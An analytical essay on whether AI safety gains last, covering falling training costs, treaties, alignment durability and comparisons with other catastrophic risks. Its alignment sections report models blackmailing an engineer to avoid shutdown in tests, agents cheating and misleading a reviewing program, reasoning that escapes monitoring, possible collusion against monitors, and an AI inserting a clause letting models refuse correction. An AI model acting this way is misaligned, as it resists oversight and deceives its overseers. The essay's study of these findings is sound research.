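Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated gains of about a factor of three a year, but it used the cost of running open models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of about 20. The institute favours an international halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

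Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and only these efficiency gains reduce the cost.

| Yearly gain | Source | Cost reaches $1 million after | Cost reaches $100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years | 3 years |
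| 20× | MIRI | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely reveal how much computation they use, and developers can tune models to do well on tests. Some of the measured gains may also come from techniques that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a group with a small budget would benefit less than the table suggests.

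Followers have another advantage, though, because they can train a new model on an existing model's answers. In an early example Ho cites, researchers kept 97% of a language model's ability with 3% of the original computation. A hosted model can therefore help others catch up even if nobody steals its weights.

Most people who want the capability will not have to train a model, because someone else will publish one that has it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyberattack skills that summer, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. The groups use different tests, so these figures do not show whether the lag has started growing again.

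If training costs fall tenfold a year, the $100 million model would still cost $26–46 million to train four to seven months later. Once one developer has paid that and published the model, everyone else pays only to run it, which can cost very little. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that did not get as far.

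The cost of training therefore protects the public only until the first capable developer publishes. If no developer published, a group with $1 million would have to wait about two years with training efficiency improving tenfold a year, or four years with it improving threefold. The group would also need chips and skilled staff. An agreement not to publish could make the delay several times longer, but on these figures not permanent.

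### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for preventing the spread of dangerous AI. They worry about terrorists and small hostile states, which threats of retaliation may not deter. One engineered pandemic could kill millions, so stopping most attacks may not be enough. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, along with controls on chips and better security. Governments have used similar measures to keep nuclear material away from terrorists for decades.

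Toner accepts most of this account of the danger but thinks permanent prevention is the wrong goal, because it would need ever more surveillance and would fail anyway. She would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. Better forecasts start the buffer earlier, and keeping new models private for a time delays its end.

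A short-lived barrier can then have lasting value. As with a step risk, it has to hold only until the defences are ready, and its value depends on how much people strengthen those defences in the meantime. Suppose hospitals and utilities fix half of their remaining weaknesses every six months. A four-month buffer leaves 63% of the weaknesses in place when attackers get the capability, a seven-month buffer leaves 45%, and a two-year buffer leaves 6%. If fixing half takes them two years, the same buffers leave 89%, 82% and 50%.

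The present lag therefore gives a well-run software company enough time but is far too short for a typical hospital. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, makes the same point in The Next Web, saying that ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week. But The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

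Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. They argue that trying to prevent the spread of advanced AI fails as soon as one capable developer doesn't comply, and that it concentrates power in a few companies whose mistakes would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whatever model an attacker has. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across many messages.

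Their case depends partly on AI changing society slowly, over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Slow adoption is reassuring about some risks, but here it may delay defenders more than attackers, because criminal groups do not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator.

The two sides are closer than their public positions suggest. Toner supports brief delays in releasing dangerous models, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about dangers for which no good defence exists. If a vaccine can't arrive in time to stop an engineered virus, a longer buffer only postpones the harm, and permanent prevention becomes more attractive even though it is intrusive and may fail.

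The buffer may already be over for help with known pathogens. Toner thought in 2025 that it had begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI was describing a system that used a version of its o3 model, which scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The index does not measure skill in biology, so the comparison is only suggestive.

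Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control, and she accepts that if AI progressed very fast, people might not be able to adapt even to misuse.

### A treaty to stop the cost from falling

Another response is to stop the erosion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The four researchers work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction.

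The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could continue using existing models. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

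Limits on hardware would not be enough, because training would become more efficient. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips need two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the same run would take ten weeks after one year and one week after two. To keep the run at two years, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one or two within a year, or to five if efficiency only tripled. Before long they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

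They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven in a single step. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation and make the limits irrelevant.

Enforcing this would be harder than enforcing the ban on CFC-11, because research leaves no trace in the air. The proposal relies on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers, and on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

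The treaty would, in effect, be an attempt to make AI knowledge fade when people stop practising it, as knowledge of nuclear weapons design does. It could succeed only in part, because published papers would survive and engineers would keep related skills by working on permitted systems such as self-driving cars. But even if no knowledge faded, stopping the cost of a capability from falling would allow controls on chips to last much longer.

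The treaty is still a barrier, because the chips would remain in monitored buildings and a government that withdrew could quickly resume large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries had also dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take ten years or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep benefiting from existing AI, and because they thought governments would accept this more readily.

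The November 2025 proposal acknowledges that the political will for even this version does not exist. Meanwhile, the proposed limits are becoming less effective. If efficiency has improved tenfold since the proposal appeared, a run of 10^24 operations can now achieve what then took 10^25.

Scher and colleagues reply to supporters of adaptation that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence will work, and that superintelligence would probably produce at least one of them. This is plausible for biological weapons and hard to assess for technologies that nobody has invented. Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues respond that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be worse, but that comparison assumes that someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon and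 keep it under control.

### How long promises and laws have lasted

Chip controls, publication limits and a treaty all depend on governments or companies keeping to their decisions. Events in 2026 gave some early evidence of how well they do this.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, less than two and a half years later, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company can usually withdraw a public promise without anyone's permission, and stopping alone means giving up more as competitors get closer. Anthropic's promise may also have protected people less than it seemed to. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

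Laws are harder to withdraw, but legislators can postpone them. The European Union's AI Act set duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and critical infrastructure, and the first of these were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. The amendment also strengthened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of people. The delay is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models.

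The American state policies that Freitas-Groff studied probably lasted because people stopped paying attention to them. That is unlikely to happen to AI laws soon, because companies with a lot of money at stake watch them closely and the technology changes enough to give legislators regular reasons to reconsider them.

The White House made its reviews of cyber risk voluntary, so a company can leave without breaking any law. It is too early to know whether any will. Even if every company stays, reviews that cover only closed models will miss open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

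## Whether alignment methods keep working on stronger AI systems

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, without pursuing harmful aims of their own. The protective knowledge they publish is unlikely to be forgotten, but a method may stop working when the AI system changes. Smallpox vaccine worked throughout the eradication campaign because the virus hardly changed, whereas AI companies replace their models several times a year.

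Publication preserves knowledge of alignment methods, but developers also have to use them, and the methods have to work on each new model. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and Leike then pursued much the same plan at Anthropic. Here the knowledge survived, but one developer cut back the work. Whooping cough vaccination failed differently, because health workers kept giving the vaccine while its protection wore off.

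### Safety tax functions

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) uses a curve to describe how much new safety work stronger systems might need. Let C be the capability of a dangerous technology and S(C) the investment in safety needed to avert the danger at that capability. If we measure both by the total money spent on them, S(C)/C is the "safety tax". At a tax of 10%, developers have to spend ten cents on safety for every dollar they spend on capability.

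In a once-and-done problem, S levels off after someone finds a solution. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals by letting a receiver reconstruct a damaged message. In an ongoing problem, S keeps rising. The standard example is computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new ways in.

Most problems probably have elements of both. Error-correcting codes make every message slightly longer, and computer security includes some permanent fixes. The table gives invented figures for the three cases, with the safety tax in brackets.

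| Total spent on capability | Safety needed, once-and-done | Safety needed, ongoing | Safety needed, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 billion (1%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.01 billion (1%) |
| $10 billion | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) |
| $100 billion | $50 billion (50%) | $10 billion (10%) | $50 billion (50%) |
| $1,000 billion | $50 billion (5%) | $100 billion (10%) | $59 billion (5.9%) |
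| $10,000 billion | $50 billion (0.5%) | $1,000 billion (10%) | $149 billion (1.5%) |

In the mixed case, developers solve the main problem by the time they have spent $50 billion on safety. After that, every extra $100 spent on capability requires $1 spent on safety. The tax peaks at 50% and then falls towards a long-run level of 1%.

The ongoing problem eventually costs the most, but the mixed one may be more dangerous. Suppose developers always spend 10% on safety, and the amount they need rises linearly between the rows of the table. In the mixed case, they spend enough on safety until their capability spending reaches $10 billion, too little from there until about $544 billion, and more than enough afterwards. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether competing developers can agree to pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the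 long-run level.

A single curve is a simplification. No amount of spending removes all the risk, so each level of risk that people might accept has its own curve. For AI, these curves may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### Where the peak might be for AI

Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) argues that the safety tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research lab, and a company watching for signs of manipulation could probably stop them from steering it. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, somebody will have worked out much of the general theory of aligning it, and the tax will have fallen.

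AI also differs from other technologies because it can do both safety and capabilities research. If it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the tax rises. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is most likely in the middle period, partly because capabilities progress is easier to measure and so easier to automate.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about any of this, and the expected fall after the peak seems the weaker half of the argument because a new kind of AI could make the accumulated methods obsolete. Will Aldred, a commenter, gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence aligned with its developers' intentions would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe through philosophical error. Cotton-Barratt replied that building safer systems requires a more modest skill, reasoning well about factual questions that can't be tested directly.

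### What carried over in Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, show how an alignment method can stop working. In tests using fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer after learning that engineers planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chatting, but not for models that could act on their own with software tools.

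The researchers then compared ways to close the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. That model's initial training ended before the tests became public, so the data used in it could not have described them. The model misbehaved in 22% of test runs, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

They first tried training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%. A set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a temptation, rather than facing one itself, did equally well. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest one and looked much less like the test.

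The model trained on advice also behaved best overall on a broader automated audit, whereas training on copies of the test scenarios had little effect outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training directly on test scenarios can therefore make a developer less safe in one respect, because it removes the test failures that would have warned the developer but leaves most of the problem.

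In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and none were about blackmail. In a smaller model, the documents' benefit also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

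These results are good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to stronger models. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it made other changes at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how scale affects the techniques, and they don't expect the techniques to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. They also don't fully understand why several of the techniques work, so, as with the British navy's use of lime juice, it is hard to predict when they will stop working.

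Another Anthropic project suggests that the same alignment training can affect models differently depending on what they have already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. A developer can therefore follow a published method exactly and still get a different result.

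### Better alignment and higher stakes

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over much better than others, since Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

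Lindsey also reports that one safety method is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI similarly found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which takes far more research than reading text. The problem is ongoing because the new capability weakens the old protection.

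In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. Models are still sometimes dishonest, and they still exploit flaws in their tasks and fail against determined attackers, while people trust them with more important work. On this account, a barrier can fall behind a growing hazard even while it is getting stronger.

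Barak drew the graphs from intuition, so they cannot settle how wide the gap is. He also reports that alignment has kept improving, partly because models can monitor one another, even though developers can no longer rely on people to supervise everything that models do. This monitoring works only while models don't secretly cooperate or scheme against their developers. If they began to, Barak says, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

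Safety checks might also become less effective with use, as insecticides did in the malaria campaign. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider developers who repeatedly modify a model and correct it whenever a lie detector reports a problem. Each correction removes misalignment that the detector can pick up, so a growing share of what remains goes undetected. In one of their simulations, each correction also made the detector slightly less reliable.

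In another, more reassuring simulation, the developers removed any AI agent they caught drifting. This mostly left agents that drifted slowly, so the drift slowed over time. Clymer and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis is probably false for current models, whose misbehaviour looks more like something learned in training than an accumulation of random changes. They leave open whether the hypothesis will hold for stronger models.

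The problem would be harder if models kept learning after release. Most AI models today don't change while people use them, so the public uses the same model that was tested for safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. An alignment method would then have to keep working on each model as it changes, as well as on its successors.

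### Fixing problems one model at a time

Leike thinks developers can keep up by fixing problems as each model reveals them. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on programming tests. Over the following months, Anthropic's models improved greatly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to the training data were very effective.

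If capability keeps growing in small steps, researchers can adjust their methods at every step. Leike adds that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and this AI can then solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

Leike concedes that this progress came "on easy mode", while people could still read and understand the models' output. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks with no clear right answer.

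The main objection is that one uncorrected mistake could cause a catastrophe. In the 2010s many researchers expected to have only one chance to get alignment right, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others still fear there will be too little time to learn from failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that people can fail many times and recover. He says no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

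The disagreement depends on how reliably developers catch alignment failures, as an invented example shows. If each new generation of models has a 20% chance of a serious alignment failure, and developers notice and fix 99% of these failures in time, the chance that at least one gets past them over 30 generations is about 6%. If they catch only 90%, it is about 45%. A method that works model by model can therefore have an excellent record for years and become dangerous when failures get harder to notice, even if they become no more common.

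Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will have many more ways to hide what they do. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, considers most current models fairly well aligned but says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he is very worried about future ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many alignment methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

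Leike's record of repairs should make us more optimistic about failures that people can see, but it is little evidence about failures that a model can conceal, since those would not appear in the record. This problem remains even if progress is smooth, because capability could gradually grow past the point where people can check a model's work, without a sudden jump that people would notice.

### Whether AI could do the upkeep

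If every new model needs more alignment work, AI might do much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open-weight models. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored the results, and the agents never saw the test questions.

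For all ten problems, the best method also worked on a test that the agents had not been optimizing for. The gains remained when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that the knowledge carried over, although each larger model still needed its own round of training.

The upkeep was cheap, at about $4 an hour per agent. A team working for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of chips. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents because they could keep improving their methods while the people could not, and because their best result was the highest of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

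Another experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

But the agents worked only on problems that somebody already knew how to measure, so they would have had nothing to work on if a new model failed in a way that no test covered. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The small models also became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, though not by enough to fail the researchers' check. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Cotton-Barratt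 expects a peak for the same reason.

A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had run the same method again in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. Still, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a stronger one might try harder.

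A reader of Leike's post raised a deeper objection. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most alignment research, they may all make the same mistake without noticing. The models' judgement also affects every part of the work, from how they write code to which results they report, so people can't check it all separately. An AI that maintains the alignment of its successors could therefore fail at the same time as the barrier it is supposed to repair.

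Such an error can be as small as one clause. In an anecdote from *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent, and the training then failed on that point. Claude later suggested that it had probably copied a common phrase, though one case cannot show whether it had any other reason. Lundqvist found the clause because a test failed, and without a suitable test it could have stayed in the training data for the next model.

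Barak expects AI to help with alignment but not to be a "magic bullet". He thinks the work will need many rounds of experiments, and that companies will meanwhile keep giving AI more important jobs. He seems right about the timing. Automated researchers can now reduce the effort that known repairs take. The harder question is whether, by the time it matters, they will be trustworthy on problems that people can't measure.

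### How to test whether a method lasts

To show that a method is durable, researchers would have to finalize it before a stronger model existed and then test it unchanged on that model. None of the experiments above did this. The larger models that Chen and colleagues used already existed, and the biggest increase in size was less than fivefold. Anthropic has used its techniques on a series of stronger models, but it kept revising the techniques.

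A proper test would start by recording the method in full, including the training data, the amount of computation and the measure of success. Chen and colleagues already do part of this by making their agents describe each method in a document that nobody can alter after seeing the results. When a stronger model became available, researchers would train one copy with the old method and one without it. They would compare the two in situations that the method's designers had not foreseen, and again after further training on other tasks.

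The test questions would have to stay secret even if the method was public. New models are trained on text from the internet, including papers about earlier safety tests, so a model might behave well because it recognised the test. An old method would then look more durable than it was.

If the method failed, researchers could measure how much extra work it took to restore the original result. Repeating this over several generations would give a rough estimate of S(C). A steady increase in the work required would suggest that alignment is an ongoing problem. If the same method kept working without extra work, alignment would look more like a problem that only has to be solved once, although the work required could still rise to a peak later.

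## Whether AI is an outlier among catastrophic risks

If each new generation of AI models needs fresh safety work, gains in AI safety may fade faster than gains against other catastrophic risks. The argument that AI is an outlier in this way runs as follows:

1. The main gains in other fields remove hazards, and they last without upkeep.
2. Most gains in AI safety are barriers, or methods that may stop working on the next model.
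3. The AI hazard keeps growing, while any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach.
4. So gains in AI safety are unusually short-lived.

The conclusion compares AI with other fields, so it depends as much on how long gains last elsewhere as on anything about AI.

### How much safety elsewhere comes from removal

The claim that other fields make progress by removing hazards fits smallpox and the declared chemical weapons, but not most other cases. People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and rinderpest (a disease of cattle), and hold back the rest with vaccines, drugs, clean water and other barriers. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still more than enough for a catastrophe. Governments have avoided one through restraint, deterrence, treaties and careful control of the weapons, all of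 which need upkeep. Most climate measures are laws that someone has to enforce or equipment that someone has to replace.

Even the hazard removals left something to guard, including two collections of smallpox virus and thousands of plutonium pits. But guarding what remains costs far less than holding back the original hazard. Keeping WHO's smallpox vaccine reserve, for example, cost far less than the routine vaccination that eradication made unnecessary. No AI safety measure has yet reduced upkeep by that much.

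Barriers also seem to last longer in other fields. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, whereas Anthropic kept its promise to pause for less than two and a half years. But hardly any AI safety commitments are more than a few years old, so the only ones whose full lifetimes we can observe are those that ended quickly. Early nuclear agreements were fragile too. The voluntary halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted three years, but the treaty against testing in the atmosphere that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 is still in force.

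Only a weaker version of the premise is therefore true. Other fields have achieved a few large hazard removals that need little upkeep, and AI safety has achieved none.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Governments could remove a large part of the AI hazard, because developers of frontier models depend on scarce chips much as bomb-makers depend on plutonium or enriched uranium. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, all of which rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Scher and colleagues estimated that if countries dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take ten years or more. By comparison, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India each took four to ten years to build their first bomb.

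In one respect, chips would be easier to get rid of than nuclear material. They wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If chip factories stayed closed, the world's stock of useful chips would shrink without anyone destroying them.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in other respects. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but the number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability falls every year. Each warhead also needs its own nuclear material, while anyone who has a trained model can copy it and run each copy on far fewer chips than training required. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases their weights.

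Destroying chips would therefore do little about dangerous models that people already have. It would also sacrifice much more than destroying weapons-grade uranium, because scientists, hospitals and businesses use the same chips, while the uranium has few civilian uses. Most AI safety gains are barriers partly because governments want to keep using the technology, so they look for ways to control it without destroying it.

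AI developers can also remove hazards on a smaller scale, by fixing software flaws or leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. But others can later reverse the effect of leaving material out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, but that other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

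### Whether other dangers get cheaper too

Epoch AI's best guess is that an AI capability that costs $100 million to reach this year will cost $1 million in two years. AI would not be an outlier in this respect if other dangerous technologies were getting cheaper at the same pace. Biology is the most likely match, because laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that charge by the base pair, the unit of DNA length.

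*An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems* (2026) estimates that the cost of synthesizing DNA (making it to order) has historically fallen by 16.7% a year, and the cost of sequencing DNA (reading it) by 47.9% a year.

Advertised prices for genes suggest a slower decline in synthesis costs. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists four suppliers whose prices in August 2026 ranged from $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair, with a median of $0.11. According to *On DNA and Transistors*, the supplier GenScript put the price in 2014 at $0.34. A fall from $0.34 to $0.11 over 12 years is about 9% a year. The post gives $0.17 as a more reasonable figure for 2014, which would make the decline only about 4% a year.

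Long pieces of DNA, which are harder to make, may be falling in price faster. Elegen, a company that specialises in them, advertised prices from $0.15 per base pair in March 2025 and from $0.07 ten months later. These are one company's lowest list prices, so they are weak evidence about the whole market.

| What is getting cheaper | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve | Time to fall to a hundredth |
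|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI to a given capability (Epoch AI's best guess) | 90% | 4 months | 2 years |
| Running AI at a given capability, leaving out cheaper hardware (*The Price of Progress*) | 67% | 8 months | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 48% | 13 months | 7 years |
| DNA synthesis | 17% | 4 years | 25 years |
| Advertised gene prices, 2014 to 2026 | 9% | 7 years | 49 years |

Biology is therefore following the same trend as AI, but more slowly. The difference in speed was once smaller, since gene synthesis costs halved about every 15 months in the decade that Noyce and Evans described. The table also shows that reading DNA is getting cheaper much faster than making it. This helps defenders, since health officials can use sequencing to find a new pathogen in samples from patients or wastewater.

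Moreover, lack of skill, rather than the price of DNA, keeps most people from re-creating a virus. Many organisations could have afforded the DNA used in the horsepox experiment, but few had the skill to use it. Further price cuts will matter less than any change in the number of people with that skill.

Nuclear weapons have mostly not become cheaper in this way. Making the fissile material still takes an industrial plant, and companies have no large civilian market for better bomb-making, as they do for better chips and DNA synthesis. The main exception is the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity the older method needed. Centrifuge designs spread from Europe to Pakistan, and from there to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, only ten countries have built nuclear weapons in 81 years. Falling prices mostly help with climate change, because cheaper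 solar panels and batteries reduce demand for fossil fuel.

The growth of the AI hazard is harder to measure than the fall in AI's price. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% if organisations took no new measures. For five of the 24 risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with pragmatic safety measures.

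The survey counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which a single hurricane can cause. Respondents estimated how much safety measures might reduce the risk within five years, not how long the reduction would last. Their answers therefore support the view that AI is dangerous, but they are not evidence that reductions in AI risk last an unusually long or short time.

The outlier argument also assumes that protections do not remove more risk as the hazard grows. This is reasonable for a limit on chips, which restricts AI development less as training gets more efficient. But an alignment method that kept working on every new model would remove more danger as models became more dangerous, though nobody knows yet whether any method will keep working.

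### AI as a step risk

The opposite claim is that success with AI could last longer than success against any other risk. If developers built AI systems far more capable than people and the systems turned out to be safe, the dangerous period would be over. The systems could also help end other dangers, for example by developing vaccines quickly, repairing software and checking that countries comply with treaties. On this view AI is a step risk, so safety measures have to hold only until the dangerous period ends.

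One example of a step risk that ended comes from nuclear physics. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, the test went ahead, and nobody has had to guard against that danger since. But the same test began a state risk, that of nuclear war, which has lasted 81 years.

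For AI to end the danger for good, at least three conditions have to hold:

- The systems are safe, and so are the successors they help to build.
- Nobody later builds an unsafe rival, or the safe systems can contain any rival that appears.
- Control over the systems stays stable, so that the people in charge do not lose it, pass it to someone reckless or use it to seize power.

If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all three would hold with a probability of only 51%.

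Preventing unsafe rivals may be the hardest condition to meet, because building one gets cheaper every year and more people can afford it. Supporters of the step-risk view can reply that safe systems will improve too, and that whoever spends the most on AI will usually stay ahead. But staying ahead is enough only if defending is not much harder than attacking. If a single attack with a weaker system could kill most people, safe systems would have to stop every rival before it acted.

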